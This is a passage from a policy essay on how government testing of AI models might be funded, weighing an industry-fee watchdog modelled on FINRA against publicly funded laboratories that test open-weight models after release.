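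Public money can come with political control, as the administration's changes to the Center have shown. Charging the industry could reduce dependence on Congress. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). FINRA gets its money from the firms it regulates. An AI version could scale its fees to company size, but the largest developers would provide most of its budget, and the plan already included industry input on how the watchdog vetted models.

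Public funding also does not settle the dispute over standards. A government tester can measure how much a model helps with a weapon, but someone with public authority must still decide how much help is too much. Foreign governments may distrust that decision or the tester's secret methods, even when no developer has paid for the test.

Public money may be best spent outside the mandatory regime. A government laboratory could test a sample of models below the compute threshold, starting with open-weight models it can download without permission. It would charge small developers nothing and could share its methods with laboratories abroad. Many of the tests would happen after release, too late to recall a dangerous model, but the laboratory could still warn the people who need to defend against it.
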